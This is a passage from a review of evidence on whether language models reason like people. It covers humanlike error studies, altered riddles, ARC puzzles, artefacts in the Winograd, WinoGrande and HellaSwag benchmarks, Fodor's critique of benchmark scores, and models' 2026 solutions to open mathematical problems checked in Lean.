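Models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes were the ones the theory predicts for people. The correlation between ranking and this share was a modest 0.36, so ranking accounted for about 13% of the variation between models. Among the 19 models with published estimates of the computation used in training, the correlation between that computation and this share was 0.49.

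Richardson and colleagues compared the models' answers with a theory's predictions of how people would answer, and no participants answered the 383 problems. If the theory is wrong about some of the problems, the mistakes counted as human on those problems are not ones that people tend to make. The problems were also chosen to provoke fallacies, so stronger models may still reason better in general even though their accuracy on these problems was no higher.

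### One word in an everyday story

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on short stories about everyday causes and effects, asking which of two words better completed each story. In one story, soup was on a stove and Ali turned the stove on. Nearly everyone chose "warmer" for what happened to the soup. When the soup was on a table instead, the expected answer was "colder", but people and models often failed to give it. People usually answered correctly when asked instead where the soup must have been if it got colder.

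People were right 71% of the time on average. The table compares their accuracy on eight kinds of story with the scores of Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google. A score above zero means the model favoured the right word.

| What the story required | People, % correct | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a change of state | 92 | 15.7 |
| Expecting a movement | 88 | 12.0 |
| Expecting no change of state after a small edit | 79 | 2.7 |
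| In front or behind, with a distant city | 75 | 4.5 |
| Expecting no movement after a small edit | 70 | −1.0 |
| In front or behind, with a nearby object | 67 | 1.3 |
| North or south, with a distant city | 64 | −2.5 |
| North or south, with a nearby object | 58 | −7.3 |

The scores in the two columns fall similarly. If Ali turns round, a city or a painting to his north is still to his north, but both people and Gemma did worse with the painting than with the city.

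Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors well. Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second group of 70 people some questions again after they had got them wrong. The participants tended to repeat their mistakes, and some gave reasons for them. Some of these mistakes may be sensible readings of the story, since a reader might assume Ali was about to heat the soup.

The strongest models did better than people but resembled them less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, while Gemma 4 12B, whose answers best matched people's, got only 61%. This does not necessarily contradict Richardson and colleagues, who found more humanlike mistakes in stronger models, because they looked only at wrong answers, on problems where stronger models did not score higher. Studdiford and Lupyan compared all the answers, on problems where stronger models made fewer mistakes. A model that answers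 the soup question correctly differs from people on that question, even if its few remaining mistakes are ones that people also make.

### Why shared errors can have different causes

A model that makes errors similar to people's is humanlike in one of the three senses, its pattern of errors. Those errors are weaker evidence of a similar mechanism, because models learn from text that people wrote. That text contains people's mistakes and their beliefs, including the belief that students are not usually professors. If most people who answered the card puzzle on the web chose D and 3, a model trained to predict text would learn to choose them too, whatever computation it used.

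Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, as did Richardson and colleagues, so the models can't simply have copied the answers. But a model could have learned a general habit from human text, such as accepting arguments with plausible conclusions. Some problems may also be hard for many kinds of solver, as some sums were for both Ana and Ben.

More specific predictions can help separate these explanations. According to the erotetic theory, people drop possibilities as they take in each new premise, so the order of the premises should matter. When Richardson and colleagues reversed that order, many models made significantly fewer of the predicted mistakes, as people do. A general preference for plausible conclusions would not easily explain this, since the conclusions were about imaginary substances and stayed the same. The result makes it more likely that these models use a process similar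 to people's, though many other processes are also sensitive to order.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models and identified some neurons, the individual units of the network, that responded mainly to the particular things in a story, and others that responded mainly to its causal structure. When they disturbed the neurons, those tied to particular content turned out to be mostly responsible for the match with people's answers. They concluded that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. Their evidence for the models comes from intervening directly, but their evidence for people is the similarity of the errors, and it is disputed whether similar errors show similar reasoning.

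### Riddles without a trick

People and models can also fail in opposite ways. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In an altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is nothing to solve.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 pairs, each with a real riddle and an altered version. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every item ten times. A hundred people recruited through Princeton University answered six items each, three real and three altered. Models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% and 80.5%, respectively.

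Models and people also made different kinds of mistakes. Models had read a trick into the riddle in 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, while people had taken the riddle too literally in 58% of their wrong answers to real ones. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, although Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that there was no trick.

Memory explains part of the difference. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle to continue, and some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. When a human participant already knew a riddle, the researchers dropped that answer. The scores on real riddles therefore compare people solving puzzles with models that were often remembering them.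 The altered riddles give a fairer comparison because neither people nor models are likely to have seen them.

Even there, the conditions differed. People could think for as long as they liked before writing an answer. The researchers asked the models for a definite answer with a one-sentence explanation and collected no responses with extended reasoning switched on. The 50.7% is a good measure of how these models answer immediately, but not of how often they would notice the missing trick if they worked through the question first.

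A strong memory can also keep a system from using an ability it has. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. They describe small transformers that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept making mistakes on new sums, because memorised answers interfered until further training removed those answers. Similarly, a model might be able to work out that Monday comes three days after Friday and still answer the cowboy riddle by saying that Friday is a horse. The errors on altered riddles are clearly unlike people's, but they don't show that the models cannot reason about the questions.

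### Wrong rules in grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Since the solver draws the answer cell by cell, a wrong answer contains much more information than a wrong "yes" or "no".

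LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for rules that could have produced each of 6,261 different wrong answers from people and 4,166 from open reasoning models. For every puzzle, they had a short program that gave the correct answer. They asked a language model to change a few lines of it, ran the changed programs, and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

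In one puzzle, the correct rule is to pick the least common object. A program that picks the rightmost object instead reproduces one of the wrong answers people gave. The rightmost rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so whoever used it had explained only part of the evidence.

This method reproduced about half of the wrong answers from people and about half of those from models. In both groups, the programs tended to be simpler than the correct rule, to fit only some of the examples, or to connect the wrong features of the grid. Some of the shortening came from the editing method itself, so LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to correct answers for comparison. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for people's errors were 19% shorter than the original, compared with 5% for correct answers.

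These results are evidence that models' failures have something in common with people's. Many of the models' wrong answers, like people's, follow a rule that is nearly right. But a program that draws the same grid as a person may not describe what the person did, and the method typically found two different programs for each human error. It also left half of the errors unexplained, and people and models could differ most in those.

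### Thinking aloud in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the test, consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud as they played. They collected 144 successful games from 64 people and compared them with 119 successful games by models, whose written reasoning was public.

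People and models played similarly in many ways. People compared the game to something familiar in 26% of their games, and models did so in 22%. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from a Mario game, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. Both groups tested hypotheses and corrected most of their false conclusions about the rules. People corrected 11 of the 15 found in their reports, and models corrected 451 of the 593 found in their records.

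People explored without a definite hypothesis more often than models did, and they more often described rules loosely. One player said that an enemy was following the player's path and used this to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it was. A model described another enemy's route by listing five exact row numbers. Liu and colleagues found loose descriptions in 50% of the human games and 14% of the models' games.

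Some of that difference may come from how the two groups played. The models used software, called a harness, that helped them remember earlier events or build a simulation of the game. A simulation needs exact numbers, but a person talking during a game has little reason to count squares. The number of false conclusions is also hard to compare, because people leave many of their thoughts unspoken, while the models left long written records. Asking people to write down each rule precisely enough for someone else to program it would show whether they understood the games loosely or only described them loosely.

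## Benchmarks of commonsense reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lets researchers compare many systems on one scale. Much of the evidence described so far came from people looking for failures. Benchmarks have mostly supplied evidence for human-like reasoning, because models went from guessing to near-human scores on several of them within a few years. Critics reply that the models got the right answers for the wrong reasons.

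### Choosing what a pronoun refers to

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis:

- "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."
- The same sentence with "advocated" instead of "feared".

Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The sentences differ by one word, which seems to change the answer only for someone who knows why a council might refuse a permit. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema. He published a fuller version of the proposal with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012.

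Several rules were meant to exclude shortcuts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of pairs that break them. In a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are carcinogenic, "they" must refer to the pills, since women can't be carcinogenic. In a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could guess the answer from how often "racecar" and "fast" occur together. The tester also shows only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignores the special word, for example by always picking the nearer noun, will be right only half the time.

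In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and the reader must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. In another, a sack of potatoes is above or below a bag of flour, so "it" has to be moved first. People answer such questions without noticing that they have reasoned, but a logical account of what "too large" means here is fairly complicated.

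Douglas Hofstadter doubted from the start that the test would work. In February 2011 he wrote to Davis that engineers would look for "clever tricks" to handle this one type of sentence and ignore the wider problem of understanding language.

### From 58% to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016. Six systems entered a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, which were similar to the schemas but did not come in pairs. The best system got 58% right. According to the contest's website, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round.

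Transformers raised scores within three years. A model by Vid Kocijan and his colleagues scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences in May 2019. By November, another group's model had scored 90.1%, close to the 92% to 97% that people score.

Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and others later reviewed the history of the Winograd Schema Challenge. They accepted that models had largely beaten the test, but concluded that solving Winograd schemas is not a good stand-in for commonsense reasoning. Hofstadter and others had made this objection years before any system succeeded, although Davis and Morgenstern may appear to have changed the standard after the fact, because they had helped to create the challenge. Whether the objection is right depends on how the models found their answers.

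### Filtering out the easy questions

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported the 90.1% in *WINOGRANDE*, but they suspected that the schemas contained artefacts, accidental regularities that let a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. So they built a larger collection, WinoGrande, and tried to remove such artefacts from it automatically.

Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of sentences, each including a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. Other workers then checked the questions, and 68% passed. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered these with an algorithm called AFLite:

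1. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded.
2. They used RoBERTa to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers.
3. They trained a simple classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen lists to predict the right answer, then tried it on the rest. They did this 64 times with different random samples.
4. They gave each question a score, the share of classifiers that answered it correctly without having trained on it.
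5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 75%, and returned to step 3. They stopped when a round removed fewer than 500.

The filter left 12,282 questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test portion after training on about 41,000 questions, including those the filter had removed. People scored 94.0%, based on the majority answer of three workers to each question.

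The AFLite filter deleted a pair of sentences about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting, in one version, or dull, in the other. The filter could exploit the link between the pleasant word and the thing the monkey liked, but a person who understands the sentence makes the same connection. AFLite applies simple classifiers to lists of numbers produced by a network already trained on the task. A classifier might succeed because of an artefact or because the network had represented the meaning well, and AFLite removes the question in either case. Low scores on the remaining questions are therefore partly due to selecting questions that such a network found hard.

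### Filtering the wrong answers

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) filtered the wrong answers instead of the questions. Each question gives the start of a video description or how-to article and four possible endings. In one question, a woman is outside with a bucket while her dog tries to avoid a bath. In the real ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

A language model generated many false endings for each opening. Zellers and colleagues then trained a second model, BERT, on most of the questions to distinguish real endings from false ones, and tested it on the rest. They replaced the false endings that BERT easily identified with ones that were harder for it to identify. They then split the questions again and repeated the process until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Finally, crowd workers looked for false endings that seemed realistic, and the researchers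 replaced those.

BERT had scored 86.7% on an earlier test of this kind, and 74.8% when given only the endings. On HellaSwag it scored 47.3%, compared with 25% for guessing and 95.6% for people. Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching the human score would take a billion hours of training on a fast graphics card unless algorithms or hardware improved. Six years later, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone could download scored 92% on the public questions.

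The human figure is the majority vote of five people on questions selected because workers agreed on them. Before that selection, people got only 60% of the questions based on video descriptions right. Some of the original gap between people and models arose because HellaSwag kept questions that people answered correctly and used wrong answers that a machine had failed to detect.

### Right answers from part of a question

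Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for artefacts by deleting parts of Winograd sentences. One version removed the trophy and the suitcase, leaving roughly "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only "because it is too large". Nobody could sensibly answer such questions, so a score well above 50% would indicate an artefact or a memorised sentence.

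A version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande scored 61% and 65% on the two mutilated versions of the schemas, and 90% on the complete ones. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew 30% of the answers when it scored 65%, and 80% when it scored 90%. By this rough calculation, the artefacts are substantial but explain less than half of the model's ability. On WinoGrande, its score fell to 53% on both mutilated versions, so the filter had removed most artefacts of this kind.

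They also counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right, a stricter use of pairs than in the car wash study. RoBERTa's score on the schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, and on WinoGrande from 71.5% to 58.5%. Much of this drop is arithmetic. If a model's errors were unrelated, getting both sentences right would have a probability of

0.897 × 0.897 ≈ 0.805

which is about what they found for the schemas. On WinoGrande, the same calculation gives 51%, so RoBERTa did better than it predicts. A model that ignored the special word would get one sentence right and one wrong in every pair, and score zero. The stricter scores are therefore evidence that RoBERTa usually did use that word.

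In another, more damaging experiment, they tested models that had not trained on any such questions. The models had to choose "large" or "small" to complete a sentence saying that the trophy was too ___ for the suitcase. On WinoGrande sentences rewritten in this way, six models got 53% to 59% of single sentences right but only 8% to 21% of pairs, when guessing would give 25%. Scores below chance suggest that the models often preferred the same word in both sentences. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the progress had come from training on thousands of similar questions, not from common sense learned in pretraining. That conclusion was reasonable for those six models, although the best of them got 58% of pairs right on the original schemas.

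Training data that contains test questions also casts doubt on the scores. Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text contained some of the schemas. RoBERTa answered the trophy question correctly in both mutilated forms, but it may have memorised the sentence, which articles about AI have quoted hundreds of times. When researchers paraphrased all the questions in WinoGrande's validation set in 2025, every model they tested did significantly worse, even though they found that memorisation had little effect on the original scores.

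### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

Edwin Chen of Surge checked 300 HellaSwag questions and estimated that 36% contained errors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark all 10,042 public validation questions, and people checked a sample. Gemini marked 85.1% of the questions as having at least one wrong ending that was implausible regardless of the question. For example, one ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

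A model can reject an ending like that without reading the question. Chizhov and colleagues therefore ran Google's Gemma 3 12B on several benchmarks with the question text removed. In PIQA, a model chooses the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task. Global PIQA is a more carefully edited successor. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | With the question | Without it | Guessing |
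|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79 | 65 | 25 |
| PIQA | 86 | 77 | 50 |
| Global PIQA (English) | 85 | 80 | 50 |
| WinoGrande | 59 | 50 | 50 |

WinoGrande passes this check, but it could hardly fail, because removing the sentence leaves only two names or nouns to choose between. The other three results seriously weaken the case for treating these scores as a measure of common sense.

Chizhov and colleagues emphasize that, averaged over their tests, 68% of the models' answers to HellaSwag stayed the same when the question was removed. They infer that the question plays no decisive part in most items. That seems right for a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which kept 69% of its answers, compared with about 36% expected by chance from its two scores. But Qwen 2.5 32B, which saw all four endings together, scored 92% with the question and 70% without it. Two unrelated sets of answers with those scores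 would agree about 65% of the time, and Qwen's agreed 70% of the time. Qwen's agreement rate is therefore weak evidence about whether it used the question, but the rise in its score from 70% to 92% is good evidence that it did.

Other faults make HellaSwag harder. Gemini labelled the official answer wrong in 1.1% of questions and more than one ending right in 8.0%. Llama got 62% of all questions right but only 38% of those whose official answer was incoherent. A strong model might lose points on such questions because its reasoning leads it to reject the official answer.

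Editors can correct a wrong answer key, but sometimes people disagree about what is common sense. In a 2024 study by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, 2,046 people judged 4,407 claims, saying whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most others would. Agreement was highest on plain factual statements about the physical world, but only a small share of the claims were common sense to any large group of people. A benchmark with one right answer per question works well when the question is whether a trophy fits in a suitcase. On questions about manners or motives, a model may be marked wrong for an answer that a large minority of people would give.

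### James Fodor's case against benchmark scores

In 2025 James Fodor used problems like these to argue that benchmark success shows little about a model's general competence. He also argued that failures on adversarial tests are strong evidence that models lack robust competence.

Fodor thinks a benchmark score matters only if it predicts how a model will do on related tasks outside the test, and he doubts that most scores do. Developers design and train models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, and a model can learn a test's regularities without memorising any answers. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises a person's score but makes it a worse guide to performance on other tasks. In one of his examples, GPT-4 got 65% of physics questions right on a public test and 26% on newly generated ones.

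He adds that benchmark makers seldom check whether scores predict anything useful, and that many answer keys contain mistakes. He also rejects the assumption that a task requiring intelligence in people must require it in machines, since chess programs play well without general intelligence. He applies this even to FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Only the final numerical answer counts, so a model might find it by complicated shortcuts.

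The second half of Fodor's argument relies on tests that alter the task, including GSM-Symbolic and the experiments with reversed text. He emphasizes a 2023 study by Honghua Zhang and colleagues, who trained BERT on logic puzzles. BERT solved new puzzles almost perfectly when they came from the program that had generated its training puzzles. When a different program drew puzzles from the same range of possibilities, its accuracy fell, nearly to chance on the harder ones. The researchers found that BERT had been using statistical patterns in the first program's puzzles. Fodor argues that any large sample of problems contains such patterns, and that nobody could find and remove them all.

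He expected reasoning models to have the same weakness. He thought further training on worked solutions gives a model more steps to imitate but doesn't ensure that it learns a problem's underlying structure. He also distrusted the companies' published scores, pointing out that OpenAI had helped to fund FrontierMath and had at least some of the solutions. He concluded that language models lack reasoning abilities that hold up under irrelevant changes in wording, numbers or context.

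The puzzle study is good evidence for the first half of his argument, because BERT got a nearly perfect score without learning the general method. It also avoids a common fault of adversarial tests, since nobody chose the second set of puzzles by checking which ones BERT failed. But BERT is a small model from 2018 that had to answer without writing any steps, so the study is weak evidence about reasoning models. Those models have since proved theorems that no person had proved, and they can't have copied the proofs from their training data. Fodor could still reply that a model that can prove new theorems may be unreliable on easy questions with unusual wording.

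### One standard for passes and failures

Fodor allows that people make mistakes on long problems because of limited memory or lapses of attention, but says models fail for very different reasons. Millière and Rathkopf object to this kind of asymmetry. They observe that psychologists apply the distinction between competence and performance to people's good and bad scores alike, while researchers who study language models almost always apply it only to good ones.

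Fodor's own objections to benchmarks also apply to adversarial tests. He argues that problems people find hard may be easy for a model, but a model may also fail problems people find easy, for reasons unrelated to reasoning. He also objects that benchmark questions are not a random sample of problems, but adversarial questions are even less so. Few of the researchers who wrote the altered questions checked whether failing them predicts failure in ordinary use.

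Some asymmetry is justified, though. A robust competence survives nearly all irrelevant changes, so a few repeatable failures can refute a claim of robustness, while thousands of correct answers to similar questions can't establish it. But those failures don't show that the model has no competence, just as people's trouble with Wason's card task doesn't show that they can't reason.

Building a test from questions a model got wrong can make its failures look much worse than they are. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, and a researcher publishes the other 500 as a new test. The model's original answers score zero on that test, although it was right 95% of the time. If its errors were random slips, it would get about 475 of the 500 right on a second attempt. If it scored zero again, the weaknesses would be real and stable, but the new test still couldn't show how common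 they are. A company that published only the 9,500 questions the model got right could report a perfect score, which would be just as misleading.

Some of the 500 may be faults in the test rather than mistakes by the model. HellaSwag's public set has about 10,000 questions. If Gemini's marking is right, the answer key is wrong for about 110 of them, and about 800 have more than one right ending. A flawless solver would be marked wrong on the 110 and, if it chose at random between two right endings in each of the 800, on about 400 more. A test made from these roughly 510 "failures" would consist entirely of faulty questions. The exact number depends on how far the two faults overlap and how many endings are right, but the better a model is, the larger the share of its recorded errors that come from the test.

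A failure can also depend on how much computation the model was allowed. Huginn-0125 needed extra rounds of calculation to correctly answer the WinoGrande question about glow sticks that were too big for their jars. A tester who stopped the model earlier would have recorded a lack of common sense.

We can't tell from one item how often this happens, and a preference may shift for reasons other than better reasoning. One could check this by changing "too big" to "too small", which makes "jars" the right answer. If Huginn still moved towards "glow sticks" with more rounds, the extra computation would have changed its preference without improving its understanding of the sentence. However, Millière and Rathkopf also report that Huginn's scores on whole reasoning benchmarks rose with more rounds, which makes a lucky shift less likely.

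### BrainBench

Tang (2026) openly chose the questions in *BrainBench* to make models fail, basing them on mistakes that models had already made, including the car wash mistake. The benchmark has 100 short questions in 20 categories. One question asks whether someone whose boat needs repair should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider.

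Of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and its smaller version scored lowest, at 39.7%. Extended thinking added only about 3 points for each of the two models that Tang tested with and without it. The models averaged 40% on questions that require bringing an object along, the same kind of hidden constraint that gave models the most trouble in the car wash studies. Three of the questions never received a correct answer from any model.

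Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not test them on any people, which Tang acknowledges as a limitation. Without human answers, it is hard to tell whether the three questions that every model failed expose a shared weakness or have a debatable answer key. For instance, someone whose home internet is down can google the problem on a phone, and someone with a badly damaged boat might walk to the dock to arrange a tow. When Opper's survey put the car wash question to 10,000 people, more than a quarter gave the unexpected answer. Tang's reported totals are also inconsistent with the described method, since ten runs of each question would make 1,000 answers per model, but the published totals are out of 300.

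CORE-100, the paired benchmark from the car wash studies, allows a direct comparison with people. People had checked its answers, and the best models were about as accurate as the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6's paired accuracy was within three points of the raters', even though the choice of questions favoured the raters. Claude scored 77.3% on BrainBench without extended thinking, but the two benchmarks differ in format and scoring, so comparing its results doesn't isolate the effect of question selection.

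## Solutions to previously unsolved problems

Language models produced well over two hundred correct solutions to previously unsolved problems in 2026. Contamination can explain a high benchmark score but can't easily explain these solutions, so they count strongly against the view that models only retrieve or lightly edit solutions they have seen.

### A faster method for 3-SAT

Suppose a host planning a dinner has to make a list of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to serve fish and whether to play music. Each guest has three wishes about these choices and will be content if at least one comes true. Deciding whether the host can please every guest is a problem computer scientists call 3-SAT. Trying every combination works, but n choices allow 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a billion for thirty choices.

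In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no method can avoid this kind of growth. More exactly, there is some fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c × n) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that needs fewer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

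2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n for any c, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and C set to 1, the exponent falls to half of n only when the host has 2²⁵⁶ choices to make, or about 10⁷⁷. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the standard method in practice.

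The result is good evidence against retrieval because experts expected the opposite. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow discussed several such assumptions, including a stronger version of this one. He admitted that nobody could be sure of them but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. A model repeating the prevailing opinion in its training text would have answered that no such algorithm exists.

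Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its proof ten days later, so Claude cannot have copied the published version. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this check by computer and rejects a proof if a single step does not follow, however persuasively it is worded.

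Someone still has to check that the theorem stated in the code is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right at first glance, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement but reject any attempted proof.

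The checking program could also have a bug. Lean's users therefore run several independent checkers on the same proof, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

A checked proof is better evidence of reasoning than a correct final answer, which a system might reach by luck or an unsound shortcut. Every step of the proof can be inspected and is valid. But the check doesn't show how the model found those steps or give people an explanation they can follow. Fortnow describes a similar gap in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a graduate student, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but he couldn't give the intuition behind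 it when his adviser asked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and primes become rarer further on. A formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a function called the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the error in the prediction grows no faster than roughly the square root of x, which is about 10⁸ for x = 10¹⁶.

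In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8), which is 10¹⁴ in the same example. No one had previously proved a limit with an exponent below 1. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

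The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, including Breitner's, accepted the proof.

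The hypothesis is therefore true, but nobody can yet give a readable account of why. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). That length is a poor guide to whether Claude's method resembled a mathematician's. Xena reports that Anthropic used 13 million lines of Lean to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s in little over a hundred pages, building on a great deal of earlier work. Much of the length may come from how models write formal proofs rather than from the underlying idea.

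### The 372 problems and the other 3,600

OpenAI announced the largest set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. It released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried.

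Reports of solved problems often omit how many the model failed to solve. When OpenAI published solutions to ten hard problems in August, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not revealed this number. Readers need it to judge how reliable a model is, but much less to judge whether a model can produce new mathematics at all. Guessing can produce some right answers to two-option questions, but not a valid proof of an open conjecture, even in 4,000 attempts. The failures are also weak evidence of a missing ability, because human experts had not solved those problems either.

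Some of the 372 results are better supported than others. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything.

The results also differ in how much they rely on earlier work. The paper with the x^(7/8) limit introduces a new technique but, according to Leech and colleagues, presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another result, from quantum computing, concerns two players who share entangled particles but cannot communicate. They play many rounds of a game at once, and the problem is to determine how fast their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially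 (for example, as 1/√n for n rounds), but he could not prove that it falls exponentially (for example, as 0.9ⁿ). For 100 rounds, these illustrative rates give 10% and 0.003%.

An OpenAI model proved the exponential version in 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that its proof starts where his paper left off and goes beyond the limits of his strategy. He had given GPT-5.5 the same problem about a month earlier, and it had made little progress. If lightly editing his paper had been enough, GPT-5.5 would have had a good chance of finding the proof, and so would Yuen, who had always meant to return to the problem. Mathematicians also normally build on one another's proofs.

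In a smaller example from physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, including several that the researchers had marked wrong until they found errors in the human solutions. A system that only reproduced human solutions would not correct those errors. However, the test scored only final answers, so it is weaker evidence about how the model works than a checked proof.

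### Search, guidance and checkable answers

A sceptic could accept all of these results but deny that they show much reasoning, arguing that the models simply search on an enormous scale. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic described in August 2026, fits this explanation well. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new result about the zeta function, but did not prove the hypothesis. The two sessions used 31 million tokens.

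*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost $100 to $1,000. The x^(7/8) limit was an exception and probably took much more computation. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying one case after another. The rest were mostly general proofs, for which blind search is impractical. If a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible options at each and only one that works, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to try. A model that succeeds must be choosing promising steps, which is a large part of what mathematicians do. But as with a chess program, this does not show that the ability is general or humanlike.

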